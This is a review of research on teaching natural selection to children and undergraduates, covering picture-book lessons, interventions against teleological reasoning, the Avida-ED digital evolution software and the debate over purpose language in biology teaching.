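Researchers can't visit every school, so Kelemen's group gave the pilosa story to six teachers in Massachusetts, who taught it to 12 classes over two or three days. Two of the teachers missed the researchers' two-to-three-hour training session and relied on what their colleagues told them. The children were in second or third grade (usually ages seven to nine) and wrote their answers in booklets instead of talking to an interviewer.

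After the story, the children acted out the change by playing pilosas. Those with thin trunks had two offspring, those with wide trunks had one or none, and the class plotted the numbers for each generation. If one pilosa in ten starts with a thin trunk, half the wide-trunked ones have one offspring, and all offspring inherit their parent's trunk width, the thin-trunked share rises to 31 per cent after one generation, 64 per cent after two and 88 per cent after three.

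The researchers analysed the booklets of 220 children. Before the lessons, 2 per cent correctly explained how a population had changed. Afterwards, 53 per cent did so for an animal they had not met in class. The share expressing any misconception fell from 85 to 23 per cent. Second-graders taught by researchers had done better, but the children in this study had to write everything down, and their lessons were far cheaper to run.

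### When a child says "needed"

Before the lessons, 61 of those 220 children explained the change by a need or a purpose. Their answers bear on whether such wording is just shorthand for a history of selection. Of the 61, 50 (82 per cent) also described a wrong mechanism, such as animals stretching their noses or growing longer arms as they got older. The other 11 gave no mechanism.

The 82 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because only nine children included the animals' efforts or an outside agent in their explanations. The other 41 mentioned a purpose in one answer and, elsewhere in the booklet, described animals growing up or simply changing. The researchers combined the two statements, but the children may not have connected them. The researchers also counted any explanation by purpose as a misconception, so they could have misjudged a child who meant selection. But even if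 all 11 children who gave no wrong mechanism meant selection, they would be fewer than one in five of those who gave goal-based answers.

Kelemen and colleagues reproduce part of an interview in which a follow-up question clarified what a child meant. A boy who had heard the pilosa story said that animals called wilkies had evolved longer legs "because that's what they needed to be able to survive", which might have been shorthand for selection. When the interviewer asked what "evolve" meant, he said that it meant "turn into", and that all the wilkies had turned into ones with longer legs. He also knew that short-legged wilkies had died because they couldn't reach the berries, and that long-legged ones had lived and had children. He had learned much of the theory of selection but combined it with the idea that every animal changes, and the researchers put him at Level 1.

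So when young children say "needed", they usually aren't using it as shorthand for a correct explanation, which supports Kelemen's view that their goal-based answers reflect a real misunderstanding. But the goal-based part of the misunderstanding may not be what makes selection hard to learn. Among children in the teacher-led classes who began with a misconception, those who had mentioned a purpose or need were just as likely as the others to explain a new animal correctly afterwards, after controlling for how many facts they had known.

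They had known more, getting an average of 3.2 of the six facts right, compared with 1.7 for children with other misconceptions. Perhaps it takes some knowledge of biology to think about what a long arm is for. Or the two groups may have thought alike. A child who writes that the animals "grew longer arms", next to a picture of fish at the bottom of a river, may consider the purpose too obvious to mention. In that case, the comparison can't show whether goal-based thinking hinders learning.

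### From one species to two

In *Inhibiting intuition*, Ronfard, Brown and colleagues (2021) continued the story to teach children how a new species can evolve. In the sequel, heavy rain washes a group of pilosas to an island without milli bugs. The only food there is another kind of bug that lives in the sea, mostly in deeper water. Pilosas with short tails, short noses and big feet catch more of these bugs and have more young. After many generations, their descendants, which scientists call miroungas, look like frogs and can no longer breed successfully with the pilosas in the desert.

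Many of the 34 second-graders and 34 third-graders who heard both stories learned to explain how one species could give rise to another, and could apply the explanation to new animals. The children took tests of working memory and of inhibition, the ability to hold back a tempting response. Those with better inhibition were more likely to learn the theory and, once they had learned it, less likely to return to their old explanations. Ronfard and colleagues conclude that the old ideas survive alongside the new one, and that children have to suppress them each time they use it. Working memory, which should also help children cope with long interviews, did not predict learning. This suggests that coping better with the interviews does not explain why children with better inhibition were more likely to learn the theory.

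Kelemen's group also made animated versions of both stories, which are available online. They randomly assigned 33 second-graders to hear the printed books or watch the animations. Children learned a good deal from either format. Those who watched the animations often did somewhat better, but the differences were not statistically significant. With 16 or 17 children per format, only a large difference would have been detectable.

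The story has since become part of a 12-lesson course for third-graders, which Puttick, Lacy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Investigating Biological Evolution*. The children first look for differences among radish seedlings and snail shells, then count the tiny hairs on photographs of radish plants and graph the results. They then watch the pilosa animation, match its events to six general steps, from a varied population to a changed one, and use the steps to explain other cases. The radishes are a sensible addition because children can see for themselves that real seedlings differ, rather than relying on a story about an invented animal. Puttick and colleagues give no test results, but CADRE's *Evolving Minds* describes a project to study how third-graders' reasoning changes during such a course.

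### How much of the learning came from the book?

Most of these studies tested the same children before and after the story and had no control group. This matters less than it would in a semester-long course, because a child is unlikely to work out natural selection unaided in an hour. Ronfard and colleagues added a control group of third-graders in their second study because some American schools had begun to teach parts of the subject at that age.

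A more serious difficulty is that the interview itself may teach the children. Before they have to explain the change, the factual questions draw their attention to food, health, offspring and inheritance, which make up most of the explanation. Few children could combine these facts when they were asked similar questions before the story, so the questions alone were not enough. But practice may have helped on the second and third attempts. *Changing Minds* suggests that the chance to explain things aloud may be a central part of why the lessons work. To separate the effect of the interviews from that of the story, researchers could give another group the same interviews with an unrelated book.

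The studies also don't test one of the main claims Kelemen's group makes for its method, that children should learn the whole theory at once instead of learning the facts separately over several years. No group of children learned the same facts one at a time, so the piecemeal approach might work just as well. The results do show that many seven- and eight-year-olds can learn the whole theory, so there is reason to doubt that they must wait until secondary school.

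The researchers wrote both the stories and the tests, and the test animals usually went through the same events as the pilosas. A test from outside the project would be more convincing, and the one a different group published in *Introducing CACIE* (2025) could be used.

### Do the gains last?

Kelemen's group aims to make the scientific explanation familiar enough to compete with children's intuitions, and to reinforce it with further lessons. The group doesn't expect a single story to remove those intuitions for good. Results with familiar animals suggest that reinforcement will be necessary. In the comparison of books and animations, before the lessons, 91 per cent of the children expressed a misconception about how new species arise. Three months after the lessons, 27 per cent did so when explaining an invented animal, but 48 per cent did when explaining how moles evolved. Their overall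 understanding of the moles was not significantly better than their understanding of an invented animal had been at the start.

The longest follow-up in any of these studies is three months. A third-grader who hears about the pilosas may wait four years or more for a full course on natural selection, and Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that only long-term research can show whether starting early makes that course easier.

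## Confronting undergraduates with their own teleological reasoning

Kelemen's group kept all talk of need out of their picture books. Some university teachers instead tell students what teleological reasoning is, show them that they use it, and contrast design explanations with selection explanations until the students see that the two conflict. Students who have seen the conflict should start to notice when they write sentences like "the bears turned white because they needed to." Jensen and Finley tried a version of this in 1995, teaching introductory biology students about Lamarck and about William Paley, who argued that living things must have a designer. Their students used fewer teleological explanations afterwards.

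Barnes and colleagues found that goal-based reasoning was associated with poorer learning in their course, which gave teachers a newer reason to challenge it. In *The impact of direct challenges to student endorsement of teleological reasoning*, Wingert, Bassett and colleagues (2022) then built such challenges into a whole semester. Their 51 students took a course on evolution and human health at a public liberal arts college in North Carolina, in one of three successive autumns.

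### What the students did in class

In lectures, the students heard a definition of teleological reasoning and compared design explanations with evolutionary ones for four cases: the limbs of the first land animals, the giraffe's neck, upright walking and the growth of the human brain. In three weekly quizzes, they picked out the design statements from a list and corrected them. The class went over the answers afterwards.

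Students also looked for purpose statements in the weekly readings and in what their classmates and the professor said. Some of these statements were legitimate. The biologist Daniel Lieberman writes in *The Story of the Human Body* that adaptations "evolve to promote health" only so far as health helps people leave more surviving offspring. Some students took this for a design statement, but in context Lieberman was describing selection. When a student said that early human ancestors evolved upright walking so that they could move more efficiently, the class judged this a design statement. It could equally have been shorthand for selection, and Wingert and colleagues don't explain how the class decided.

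In the tenth week, students wrote about whether they accepted evolution, whether the course had challenged their views, and whether their own use of teleology had changed.

### What changed over the semester

Forty-eight students completed all the surveys in the first and last weeks. To measure goal-based reasoning, the researchers asked how strongly students agreed with 20 unwarranted statements about nature, such as that bats hunt mosquitoes to control overpopulation. They measured understanding with the Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection and acceptance of evolution with a 24-item questionnaire.

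The researchers left the inventory's six teleological questions out of the score for understanding and scored them separately, as a second measure of goal-based reasoning. The quizzes had trained students to spot design statements, so a student could have improved on the six without understanding selection any better. Including them would also have made the measures of understanding and goal-based reasoning overlap.

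| Measure | Possible range | Before | After | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with unwarranted purpose statements | 1–5 | 3.00 | 2.00 | −1.20 |
| Inventory without the six questions | 0–14 | 9.00 | 10.27 | 0.48 |
| The six questions | 0–6 | 2.15 | 3.54 | 0.76 |
| Acceptance of evolution | 24–120 | 100.5 | 106.7 | 0.42 |
| Acceptance of human evolution | 8–40 | 32.7 | 35.4 | 0.46 |

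All the changes were statistically significant. Removing the six questions made a large difference, because students went from 36 to 59 per cent correct on those six but only from 64 to 73 per cent on the other 14. Just over half of the improvement on the full inventory would have come from the six.

The comparison group took human physiology with the same professor. Of 32 students, 26 provided usable data, and none of the group's average scores changed significantly. Students in the evolution course therefore probably didn't improve just by taking the surveys twice. But the physiology course did not teach evolution, so the comparison can't separate the effect of confronting students with their reasoning from the effect of a semester spent studying evolution.

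### Did rejecting purpose improve understanding?

If goal-based reasoning holds students back, those who endorsed it least at the end should have understood more than their starting scores would predict. Wingert and colleagues tested this with a multiple regression. The table shows how many more correct answers, out of 14, went with one extra point on each measure, with standard errors in brackets.

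| Factor | Understanding at the start | Understanding at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-based reasoning, measured at the same time | −2.18* (0.48) | 0.35 (0.41) |
| Understanding at the start | – | 0.51* (0.11) |
| Parents' attitude to evolution | 0.00 (0.35) | 0.23 (0.24) |
| Student's religiosity | −0.16 (0.31) | −0.36 (0.25) |
| Acceptance of human evolution | 0.00 (0.03) | 0.01 (0.03) |
| Earlier learning about evolution | 0.11 (0.30) | 0.08 (0.23) |

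*\*Statistically significant.*

At the start, goal-based reasoning was the only factor that significantly predicted understanding, and the association was strong. At the end, it no longer predicted understanding once the regression controlled for starting scores, and the coefficient had the opposite sign from the one expected. Endorsement of goal-based reasoning and understanding were still correlated at the end (−0.38), but that could be because students who began with a good understanding did well on both final measures.

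Goal-based reasoning fell and understanding rose over the same semester, but the study gives no evidence that the fall caused the rise. Endorsement of purpose statements fell in 46 of the 48 students, but 11 students scored lower on the inventory than they had at the start. So at least nine of the students whose endorsement fell also understood selection less well, by this test.

Barnes and colleagues had found that final goal-based reasoning did predict final understanding. The difference may be due to their larger sample, their three-statement scale, or their inventory score, which included the six teleological questions. With only 48 students, Wingert and colleagues could easily have missed a small effect. The result surprised them, but they still recommend the activities because goal-based reasoning had predicted understanding so well at the start. That is a weak reason, since students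 who already understand selection know to disagree with goal-based statements.

### Students who believed that God created the world

*The effects of religious views and creationism on teleological reasoning* (2023) compares students who said that God created the world with students who attributed it to purely natural forces. It appears to reanalyse the same 48 students, since the course, college and three autumns match, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier results. Fifteen students chose the creationist answer and 31 the naturalist one. The statistical comparison excludes the two who chose both. The label "creationist" is loose, because someone who thinks God created the world through evolution would have to pick from the same two answers.

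Both groups endorsed purpose statements less by 1.1 to 1.2 standard deviations, and both improved by about 0.7 on the inventory, this time with all 20 questions included. The creationist group began with a poorer understanding of selection. By the end, these students endorsed purpose statements no more than the naturalist group had at the start, but they still understood selection less well than the naturalist group had then, so learning to reject purpose was evidently not enough to close the gap.

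The paper's regression for final understanding included students' goal-based reasoning in the first week, so it provides the fairer test that Barnes and colleagues' study lacked. The researchers single out religiosity as the predictor, not goal-based reasoning. Creationist views mattered more for acceptance. They were associated with a score 2.7 points lower on the 40-point scale for human evolution, even after the regression controlled for students' starting scores. Both creationist and naturalist students became more accepting of human evolution, but only the naturalist students became more accepting of the evolution of new species and larger groups.

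Thirty-two of the 48 students mentioned religion in their tenth-week writing. Twenty-four described a conflict between religion and evolution, and 19 described ways the two were compatible, so at least 11 did both. One wrote, "I am almost leading a double life with what I believe." The survey offered only two choices, so it could not have recorded this mix of views.

The students' writing also revealed a problem with the teaching. Most students (84 per cent) wrote that they had become more aware of teleological thinking or used it less, but several seemed to have replaced purpose with chance. One wrote, "Natural selection being a completely random process does not make much sense to me," and was right to object, because selection is not random. The same student wondered whether selection itself was a process created to help organisms adapt. Contrasting design with selection does little to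 answer that idea, because in it selection itself is designed.

### Had students only learned which sentences to reject?

Students who strongly object to human evolution were unlikely to choose this course. The researchers taught it themselves at a single college, and although the surveys were anonymous, the students knew what answers the researchers hoped for. A better experiment would randomly assign students to two versions of the same evolution course, one with the activities on teleology and one with the same time spent on more examples of selection.

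The choice of measure is at least as serious a problem. Students practised identifying design statements for weeks, then judged similar statements in the survey. They could have done well by disagreeing with any claim about nature that contained "in order to" or "so that". The survey also included true purpose statements, such as that children wear mittens in order to keep their hands warm, which offered a partial check. If agreement with those had fallen too, students would probably have been reacting to the wording, but the researchers left these answers out of their analysis. Because the true statements were about human artifacts, the answers still would not have shown whether students could accept a correct selection explanation of a living thing's trait.

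The study also never scored students' own explanations of how a trait evolved. Students would have found it harder to get these right by following a rule about wording. Three other projects did score such explanations.

### When students write their own explanations

The strongest experiment is in *Influence of self-assessment and conditional metaconceptual knowledge on students' self-regulation* (Hartelt and Martens, 2024), though its participants were upper-secondary students in Germany, not undergraduates. Hartelt and Martens randomly assigned 730 students to one of two activities, both or neither. In one, students colour-coded the intuitive and scientific ideas in explanations they had written earlier. The other taught them when intuitive ideas are appropriate. For example, it makes sense to say that someone went to the kitchen to get a glass of water, but not that elephants grew longer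 trunks to reach food. *Promoting Metacognitive Awareness and Self-Regulation of Intuitive Thinking in Evolution Education* (2025) describes the colour-coding activity for teachers.

Both activities led students to use more scientific ideas. Only the lesson on when intuitive ideas are appropriate also reduced students' use of those ideas, and it made them better at spotting inappropriate wording. Hartelt and Martens's research brief, *Enhancing Self-Regulation of Intuitive Thinking in The Context of Evolution* (2024), reports that some benefits lasted until a follow-up test. Neither activity changed how aware students said they were of their own ideas. If explanations can improve without any change in reported awareness, Wingert's finding that 84 per cent of students reported a change in their thinking is poor evidence that their explanations improved.

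A much larger course study, *Is Active Learning Enough?* (Nehm, Finch and Sbeglia, 2022), also found fewer misconceptions in students' writing. It covered 1,507 undergraduates across four successive spring versions of an introductory biology course. The same biologist taught the evolution unit each time, devoting increasing shares of it to misconceptions and to active learning, in which students discuss and solve problems instead of just listening. Before the unit, roughly 30 to 40 per cent of students expressed a misconception in their explanations. The last column shows the share who did so at the end of the semester, 7 to 11 weeks after the unit.

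| Version | Unit time on misconceptions | Unit time on active learning | Students with misconceptions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 10% | 19% |
| B | 8% (about 55 minutes) | 15% | 12% |
| C | 11% (about 104 minutes) | 20% | 6% |
| D | 13% (about 92 minutes) | 36% | 5% |

Such a difference is worth an hour or two. Nehm and colleagues conclude that work on misconceptions helped beyond the effect of active learning, but versions with more of one also had more of the other. Every student in a version had the same amount of each, so there are only four combinations to compare among the 1,507 students. An earlier survey of college courses by Andrews and colleagues (2011) supports the conclusion about misconceptions. Students learned more when their instructors reported addressing misconceptions, while active learning made no detectable difference. Neither study isolates the effect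 of addressing teleology, because both covered several kinds of misconception.

Pickett, Nielson and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Reading Interventions on Student Understanding*, come closest to testing whether students merely learn which sentences to reject. Twice in a semester, 64 advanced biology majors explained antibiotic resistance in their own words and said whether they agreed that bacteria "develop mutations in order to become resistant to an antibiotic and survive". They then read a short article and answered again. The second time, every article was a refutation text, which states a misconception and explains why it is wrong. Agreement with the sentence fell from 59 to 14 per cent, but the share of students who used intuitive language in their own explanations did not change significantly (45 per cent before, 52 per cent after).

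The opposite had happened on the first occasion. Among the 27 students who read an earlier refutation text, intuitive language fell from 81 to 41 per cent, while agreement with the sentence did not fall significantly. Rejecting a teleological sentence and avoiding intuitive language are therefore partly separate, and a survey of the first can't measure the second. However, the researchers' category of intuitive language also included essentialist ideas and descriptions of bacteria as if they were people, so some students may have stopped appealing to purpose but kept using other intuitive language.

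Pickett and colleagues also compared two kinds of refutation on the second occasion. Of the 34 students who read an article on why the misconception is scientifically wrong, 7 still agreed with the sentence, compared with 2 of the 30 who read one on the intuitive reasoning behind it. Elgamal and colleagues saw a similar small advantage among their teachers. They doubt that the extra instruction time caused it, because those teachers did no better on the easier test, but that test may have been too easy to show a difference. Both comparisons favour explaining the intuition, but they involve too few people to be conclusive.

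## Watching evolution happen in software

Students usually have to take their teacher's word that mutations don't arise because organisms need them. Few classes can infect bacteria with a virus and count the survivors, as Luria and Delbrück did. But students can at least watch mutations appear and spread in Avida-ED, a free program that runs in a web browser. A team at Michigan State University adapted it from Avida, which biologists use to study evolution.

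### Programs that copy themselves

The organisms in Avida-ED, called Avidians, are short computer programs. The Avida-ED Project's *Avida-ED Lab Book* (2019) describes each one as a loop of 50 simple instructions. Most experiments start from a single ancestor, written by a programmer, that can only copy itself.

Students choose the rate of copying errors. At the default setting, each instruction has a 2 per cent chance of changing at random into another. A copy therefore contains one error on average, and about 36 per cent of copies contain none. Some errors destroy a program's ability to reproduce.

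Avidians are programs on a grid, often 30 cells by 30, that holds one program per cell. A new copy usually goes into a cell next to its parent and can replace a program already there. Once the grid is full, a program's descendants can spread only by replacing other programs, and programs that copy themselves faster tend to become more common.

Occasionally, copying errors produce a program that can perform a logic operation, such as NOT, which turns every 1 in a string of digits into a 0 and every 0 into a 1. Whether this helps depends on the environment. Students can add any of nine "resources" with sugar-like names. If they add "notose", any program that performs NOT gets extra processing power and runs faster. But performing NOT also tends to make copying take more steps. If it doubles a program's speed with notose and adds 10 per cent to the steps, the program reproduces about 1.8 times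 as fast as its rivals with notose, and about 9 per cent more slowly without it.

### Real evolution or a simulation?

Other teaching software, such as SimBio's EvoBeaker, simulates evolution. *Exploring the Relationship between Experiences with Digital Evolution and Students' Scientific Understanding* (Lark, Richmond and colleagues, 2018) argues that Avida-ED goes further because the evolution in it is real. The earlier calculation about peppered moths started from survival rates that favoured the pale form, but nobody enters a survival rate for an Avidian. How fast it reproduces depends on its own instructions and its surroundings, and we can find out only by running it.

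The philosopher Robert Pennock, who led the development of Avida-ED, allows that both descriptions can be right. In *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007), he argues that a simulation always captures some relevant property of a thing and omits another, and that what counts as relevant depends on the purpose. Avidians have no cells, proteins or sex, so they are a very crude model of a bacterium. But they vary, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer copies because of them, which is enough for a lesson on natural selection. According to The New Atlantis, Pennock finds it increasingly difficult to doubt that digital organisms are alive, but students don't have to agree with him to learn from them.

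### Does a mutation appear because it would help?

In *An Avida-ED digital evolution curriculum for undergraduate biology*, Smith, Johnson and colleagues (2016) describe an exercise that tests this. When the instructor introduced the exercise, 65 per cent of the students who answered expected a mutation for the NOT function to appear sooner if the environment rewarded that function.

Each student started a population from the ancestor with no notose present, stopped it as soon as one program could perform NOT, and wrote down the time. The student then repeated this with notose present. NOT should usually appear sooner with notose if mutations arise because they are useful, but in only about half the pairs if usefulness makes no difference.

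One student's pair of results can't answer the question, because one population will nearly always beat the other by chance. A student whose notose population came first might conclude that the Avidians had responded to the reward. The class therefore pools its results. In a class of 30, the notose population would have to come first for at least 21 students before its lead was significant by the usual standard. Smith and colleagues' students found no significant difference (p = 0.541).

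In a companion exercise, the students started with a program that could already perform NOT and let its descendants multiply for 2,000 "updates", the software's unit of time. The table shows why they needed both exercises.

| | When NOT first appears | How common NOT becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if mutations arise because they are useful | Usually sooner with notose | More common with notose |
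| Expected if usefulness makes no difference to mutation | Sooner with notose about half the time | More common with notose |
| Class results | No significant difference | More common with notose |

Both hypotheses predict that NOT will spread when it brings a reward, so a student who looks only at the final population learns nothing about where the ability came from.

The exercise works well as a demonstration, but it is a weak test. Notose has no effect until some program performs NOT, so the two populations follow identical rules until the student stops the run. The programmers had already decided the answer by making copying errors random. Luria and Delbrück didn't know how their bacteria became resistant, and their experiment could have supported either explanation. The lab book compares the exercise to theirs. Students need to learn about the bacterial experiment too, because only it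 provides evidence about living things.

A sceptical student could also object that a class of 30 is too small a sample. If notose really came first 60 per cent of the time, a class that size would get a significant result less than one time in five.

### What students learned

Lark and colleagues conducted the broadest study, which covered ten courses at eight American institutions, from a private high school to large research universities. Before and after their Avida-ED lessons, 628 students explained how variation arises and what a newly discovered life form without cells or DNA would need to evolve. The second question is a good one because students can't answer it by reciting facts about genes.

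Average scores rose significantly in six courses, all lower-level, by 5 to 15 percentage points. Even in those six, the average answer after the lessons earned only 32 to 56 per cent of the marks for an ideal one. Scores did not rise significantly in any of the three advanced evolution courses. Two of these had started with the highest scores, but the other, with 15 students, started at 19 per cent and reached only 26. There were no comparison classes.

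Acceptance of evolution rose significantly in four of the ten courses, by about 3 to 7 points on a scale from 20 to 100. The increase may partly reflect what students had learned about the software, because one of the ten statements on the questionnaire was that computer programs can create instances of evolution. Moving one step towards agreement with any statement adds 2 points to the total.

Courses with larger gains in understanding also tended to have larger gains in acceptance, with a correlation of 0.60. Lark and colleagues call this significant, but with only ten courses the correlation falls just short of significance on the usual two-sided test. It is weak support for their hope that Avida-ED can help reduce evolution denial.

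Smith and colleagues provide better evidence on need-based explanations, though from a single course at one university. They compared 100 students who used Avida-ED with 87 in a parallel class that didn't. Both groups explained how microbes evolve resistance to an antibiotic. The Avida-ED students mentioned random mutation significantly more often, and intention or purpose significantly less often. The classes had different instructors, though, and the researchers report no earlier test of whether the groups started out alike.

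The next semester, 39 students answered the same question before and after the course, and EvoGrader detected fewer naive ideas in their later answers. By then the course had added laboratory work in which students isolated antibiotic-resistant bacteria from soil. This work was so similar to the test question that the improvement can't be attributed to the software alone.

Some students still give need-based answers after using Avida-ED. *Using Avida-ED for Teaching and Learning About Evolution in Undergraduate Introductory Biology* (Bray Speth, Long and colleagues, 2009) describes a course that used the software for one 80-minute class near the end of a four-week unit on evolution. Over the unit, 124 students' scores on ten questions from the Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection rose from 51 to 68 per cent. Scores were lower, rising from 24 to 41 per cent, when students had to explain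 a cartoon in which plants and dinosaur-like animals both grow taller over time. Nineteen students still included no correct principle of selection in their explanations. The weakest answers were typically vague or need-based, for example that the plants grew taller to escape the animals.

The idea that every member of a species changes together may be easier to shift. In *Digital Evolution in Experimental Phylogenetics and Evolution Education*, Kohn (2021) adapted Shtulman's moth task for a one-semester biology course, taken mostly by students of engineering and the physical sciences. The students chose between two finished pictures, instead of shading moths themselves, and explained their choice. One picture showed dark moths becoming more common, and the other showed all the moths darkening together. Kohn classified the answers of 254 students who did the task at both the start and end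 of the course.

| Type of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Transformational | 24.0% | 12.2% |
| Variational | 53.1% | 57.9% |
| Unclear | 22.8% | 29.9% |

Transformational answers fell by half, but unclear answers increased more than variational ones did. The course also stressed variation in its lessons on lizards, mice and crickets, and Kohn says the results can't be attributed to Avida-ED alone.

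Newer trials are also before-and-after comparisons. *Evaluating the Use of Avida-ED Digital Organisms to Teach Evolution* (Abi Abdallah, Fonner and colleagues, 2020) found the largest gains in students' answers to open-ended questions. The same team's *Using Avida-ED Digital Organisms to Teach Evolution and Natural Selection* (2023) reports similar gains regardless of a student's major, year, sex or final grade. None of these studies compared Avida-ED with a simulation such as EvoBeaker, so they don't show whether it matters to students that the evolution is real.

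### From Avidians to tobacco plants

Bray Speth and colleagues also looked at what students carried over from one organism to another. In a midterm exam, the students applied the same principles to two organisms they had studied in class, Avidians and wild tobacco, whose flowers differ in length from place to place. The table shows the approximate share of correct explanations for three of the principles.

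| Principle | Avidians | Wild tobacco |
|---|---|---|
| Which trait varies | 41% | 78% |
| Variation comes from random mutation | 40% | 25% |
| Some variants reproduce more in a given environment | 30% | 50% |

Twenty-three per cent of the students explained the origin of variation correctly for Avidians but not for tobacco. Many thought that the climate or the pollinators had produced the different flowers. The Avidian lesson had covered mutation explicitly, while the tobacco lesson had been about reproductive success, so students mostly seem to have learned each principle for the organism used to teach it.

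The software also caused a mistake. When students described how Avidians differ, they most often mentioned colour, but the colours on the screen only indicate how well each program is doing. The programs actually differ in which operations they can perform.

The results for microbes and moths are more encouraging. Microbes are an easy case, because Avida-ED presents its programs as bacteria in a Petri dish feeding on sugars. Moths are less like Avidians, but Kohn's course repeatedly compared the software's results with those from living organisms. Students may need a teacher to make that comparison for them, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

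### A world that somebody built

Students might draw the wrong lesson about design from Avida-ED. Programmers wrote the ancestor, the copying rules and the list of rewards, with larger rewards for harder operations. One of Wingert's students wondered whether selection itself was created to help organisms adapt, which is nearly true in Avida-ED.

Smith and colleagues reply that nobody programs the Avidians' adaptations in advance. The programmers set the software to reward a program for performing NOT, however it does so, and random errors have to supply instructions that work. The International Society for Artificial Life similarly contrasts digital evolution with dog breeding. Breeders would decide exactly how many puppies each dog had if they could, but in most digital evolution, as in nature, an organism's number of offspring depends on how well it survives and reproduces, and on a good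 deal of chance.

The reply is correct about the solutions, but it doesn't cover the rewards. Brown beetles benefit from their colour because of how birds see, without anyone arranging it. Performing NOT makes an Avidian run faster only because a programmer decided it should. A biologist who adds a sugar to a dish of bacteria also chooses which abilities will be useful, and few people would say the biologist designed the enzymes that digest it. But the biologist, unlike the programmer, didn't have to invent the rule that makes the ability useful, because sugar already provides energy.

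Teachers can avoid much of this by switching off all the rewards. Programs that need fewer steps to copy themselves still spread, because they fill the grid faster. Teachers can also discuss the comparison with design openly. A lesson listed on OER Commons, a library of free teaching materials, has students work out how natural selection resembles the engineering design process and how it differs.

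In Smith and colleagues' comparison, the students who used Avida-ED appealed to intention and purpose less often than the others, which is somewhat reassuring. But the students were explaining how microbes become resistant, and a student could do that perfectly while believing that someone had set up the whole process. Lark and colleagues deliberately left religion out of their questionnaire. A simple test of the objection would be to ask students after the lesson who or what decided that Avidians would perform NOT, and then who or what decided the colour of the beetles.

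## Whether biology teachers should avoid the language of purpose

A teacher can spend a lesson showing that mutations don't arise to meet needs, then sum it up with "bacteria evolved resistance to survive antibiotics". Biologists often use teleological language like this. Hickman and colleagues call teleology a mistaken notion in their university textbook, yet describe sperm as "designed for the single purpose" of reaching and fertilising an egg. In 2019, Betz and colleagues found teleological language in at least 96 per cent of the undergraduate biology classes they examined.

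Some educators want teachers to avoid the language of purpose. Others would keep it and explain what it means, or teach students to notice and check it themselves.

### Three policies for one sentence

The case for avoiding purpose language is that it reinforces the errors teachers are trying to correct. *Teleology's long shadow* (Werth and Allchin, 2020) collects examples from across biology. Hormones, for instance, drift around the bloodstream and bump into cells at random until they meet one with a matching receptor, but teachers commonly say that they travel to their target cells, as if they had a destination. Werth and Allchin argue that using such language with beginners promotes the belief that molecules act deliberately or carry out somebody's plan. Their chief worry is that students who think nature has purposes may conclude that whatever is natural is morally right.

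However, they think the habit is too deeply rooted to remove, and they don't propose a simple ban. They advise teachers to stop and discuss a purpose expression when a student uses one, and to show how a scientist could say the same thing without it. Avoiding the words may not be enough. In a lecture on excretory organs, Werth (2012) stopped himself from calling the vertebrate version "the next step" in evolution, but he thought his students would have formed the idea of progress anyway, partly because of the order in which he had presented the animals. So he also explained why the idea was wrong.

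Trommler and Hammann would keep purpose language and explain it, because biologists can't do without the idea of function. A chemist can describe gastric juice by its ingredients, such as hydrochloric acid, but a biologist also wants to know its function, which is to digest food. In their view, a part's function describes what it contributes to survival or reproduction but doesn't explain where it came from. They are stricter here than Kampourakis, who accepts that a purpose can explain a trait's presence if selection favoured the trait for that purpose.

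Students often give a function when a teacher wants a mechanism. When asked how plants come to grow towards light, some answer that plants need light for photosynthesis. Trommler and Hammann want students to learn which question an explanation answers, and they point out that school curricula make this difficult by teaching functions for years before evolutionary mechanisms.

The third policy is to teach students to notice purpose language and judge it for themselves. González Galli and Meinardi object to censoring students' wording because students who have learned not to say "in order to" may still believe that needs cause mutations, and their teacher will no longer hear them express that belief.

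The table shows what each policy could do with the sentence about bacteria.

| Policy | What the class hears | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | "Random mutations made some bacteria resistant. The antibiotic killed most of the others, so resistant bacteria became more common." | Nothing suggests that the bacteria responded to a need | Students get no practice with wording they will meet in books and documentaries |
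| Keep and explain | "Resistance helps bacteria survive antibiotics. Bacteria that had it by chance left more descendants, so it spread." | Students learn what resistance does and why it spread | Some students may remember only the first sentence |
| Notice and regulate | "Bacteria evolved resistance to survive antibiotics. Does 'to survive' explain why the mutation happened, or why it spread?" | The answers reveal what students think | The discussion takes time, and students need to know the mechanism to answer well |

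Deleting "to survive" from the original sentence would achieve very little, because a student could still read "Bacteria evolved resistance" and imagine every bacterium gradually becoming resistant. The first version in the table is better mainly because it adds variation and unequal survival, which the second version also adds. Much of the apparent dispute about wording is therefore about how much of the mechanism the teacher explains.

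The dispute is also partly about definitions. Werth and Allchin define teleology as attributing intent or goal-directed agency to things, and allow that a narrow set of other uses may be legitimate. González Galli and his colleagues count any appeal to a purpose or function as teleology. Both groups would reject the claim that bacteria mutated because they wanted to live.

### The three parts of self-regulation

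González Galli has developed the third policy with Pérez and Gómez Galindo. They call its aim "metacognitive vigilance". Metacognition means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking.

Students begin by learning what teleology is. The three researchers recommend a broad definition and a list of words that often signal it, including "goal", "need" and "function". They also suggest a classroom poster reading "Beware of teleology!"

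Students then learn to recognise teleology when it is less obvious. The researchers give three explanations of antibiotic resistance:

- The bacteria mutated because they aimed to become resistant.
- The bacteria mutated to become resistant.
- The bacteria mutated because otherwise the antibiotic would have killed them.

All three contain the same mistake about where mutations come from, but the last has none of the words that usually signal it, so a teacher who only banned "in order to" would miss it.

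The remaining part is control, in which students test each expression, including their own, against the theory of natural selection. They may use the language of purpose to explain why a variant spread, but not to explain why it arose, to give evolution as a whole a direction, or to imply that anyone intended the result. By this standard, "gazelles mutated to become faster" is always wrong, but "gazelles evolved in order to be faster" could be right or wrong, so the teacher has to ask what the student means.

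Each part depends on the one before it, but a student can master the first two and still fail at the third. The biology majors in Pickett and colleagues' study learned to reject a teleological sentence about bacteria but did not reduce the intuitive language in their own explanations.

González Galli and Meinardi suggest several exercises. Students can rewrite "Nature has provided llamas with a thick coat of hair" without the purpose, or explain how the origin of a bat's echolocation differs from that of a submarine's sonar. They can also reread explanations they wrote before the course and look for teleology in them. This last exercise seems especially useful because students have to judge their own writing rather than a sentence the teacher has already marked as suspicious.

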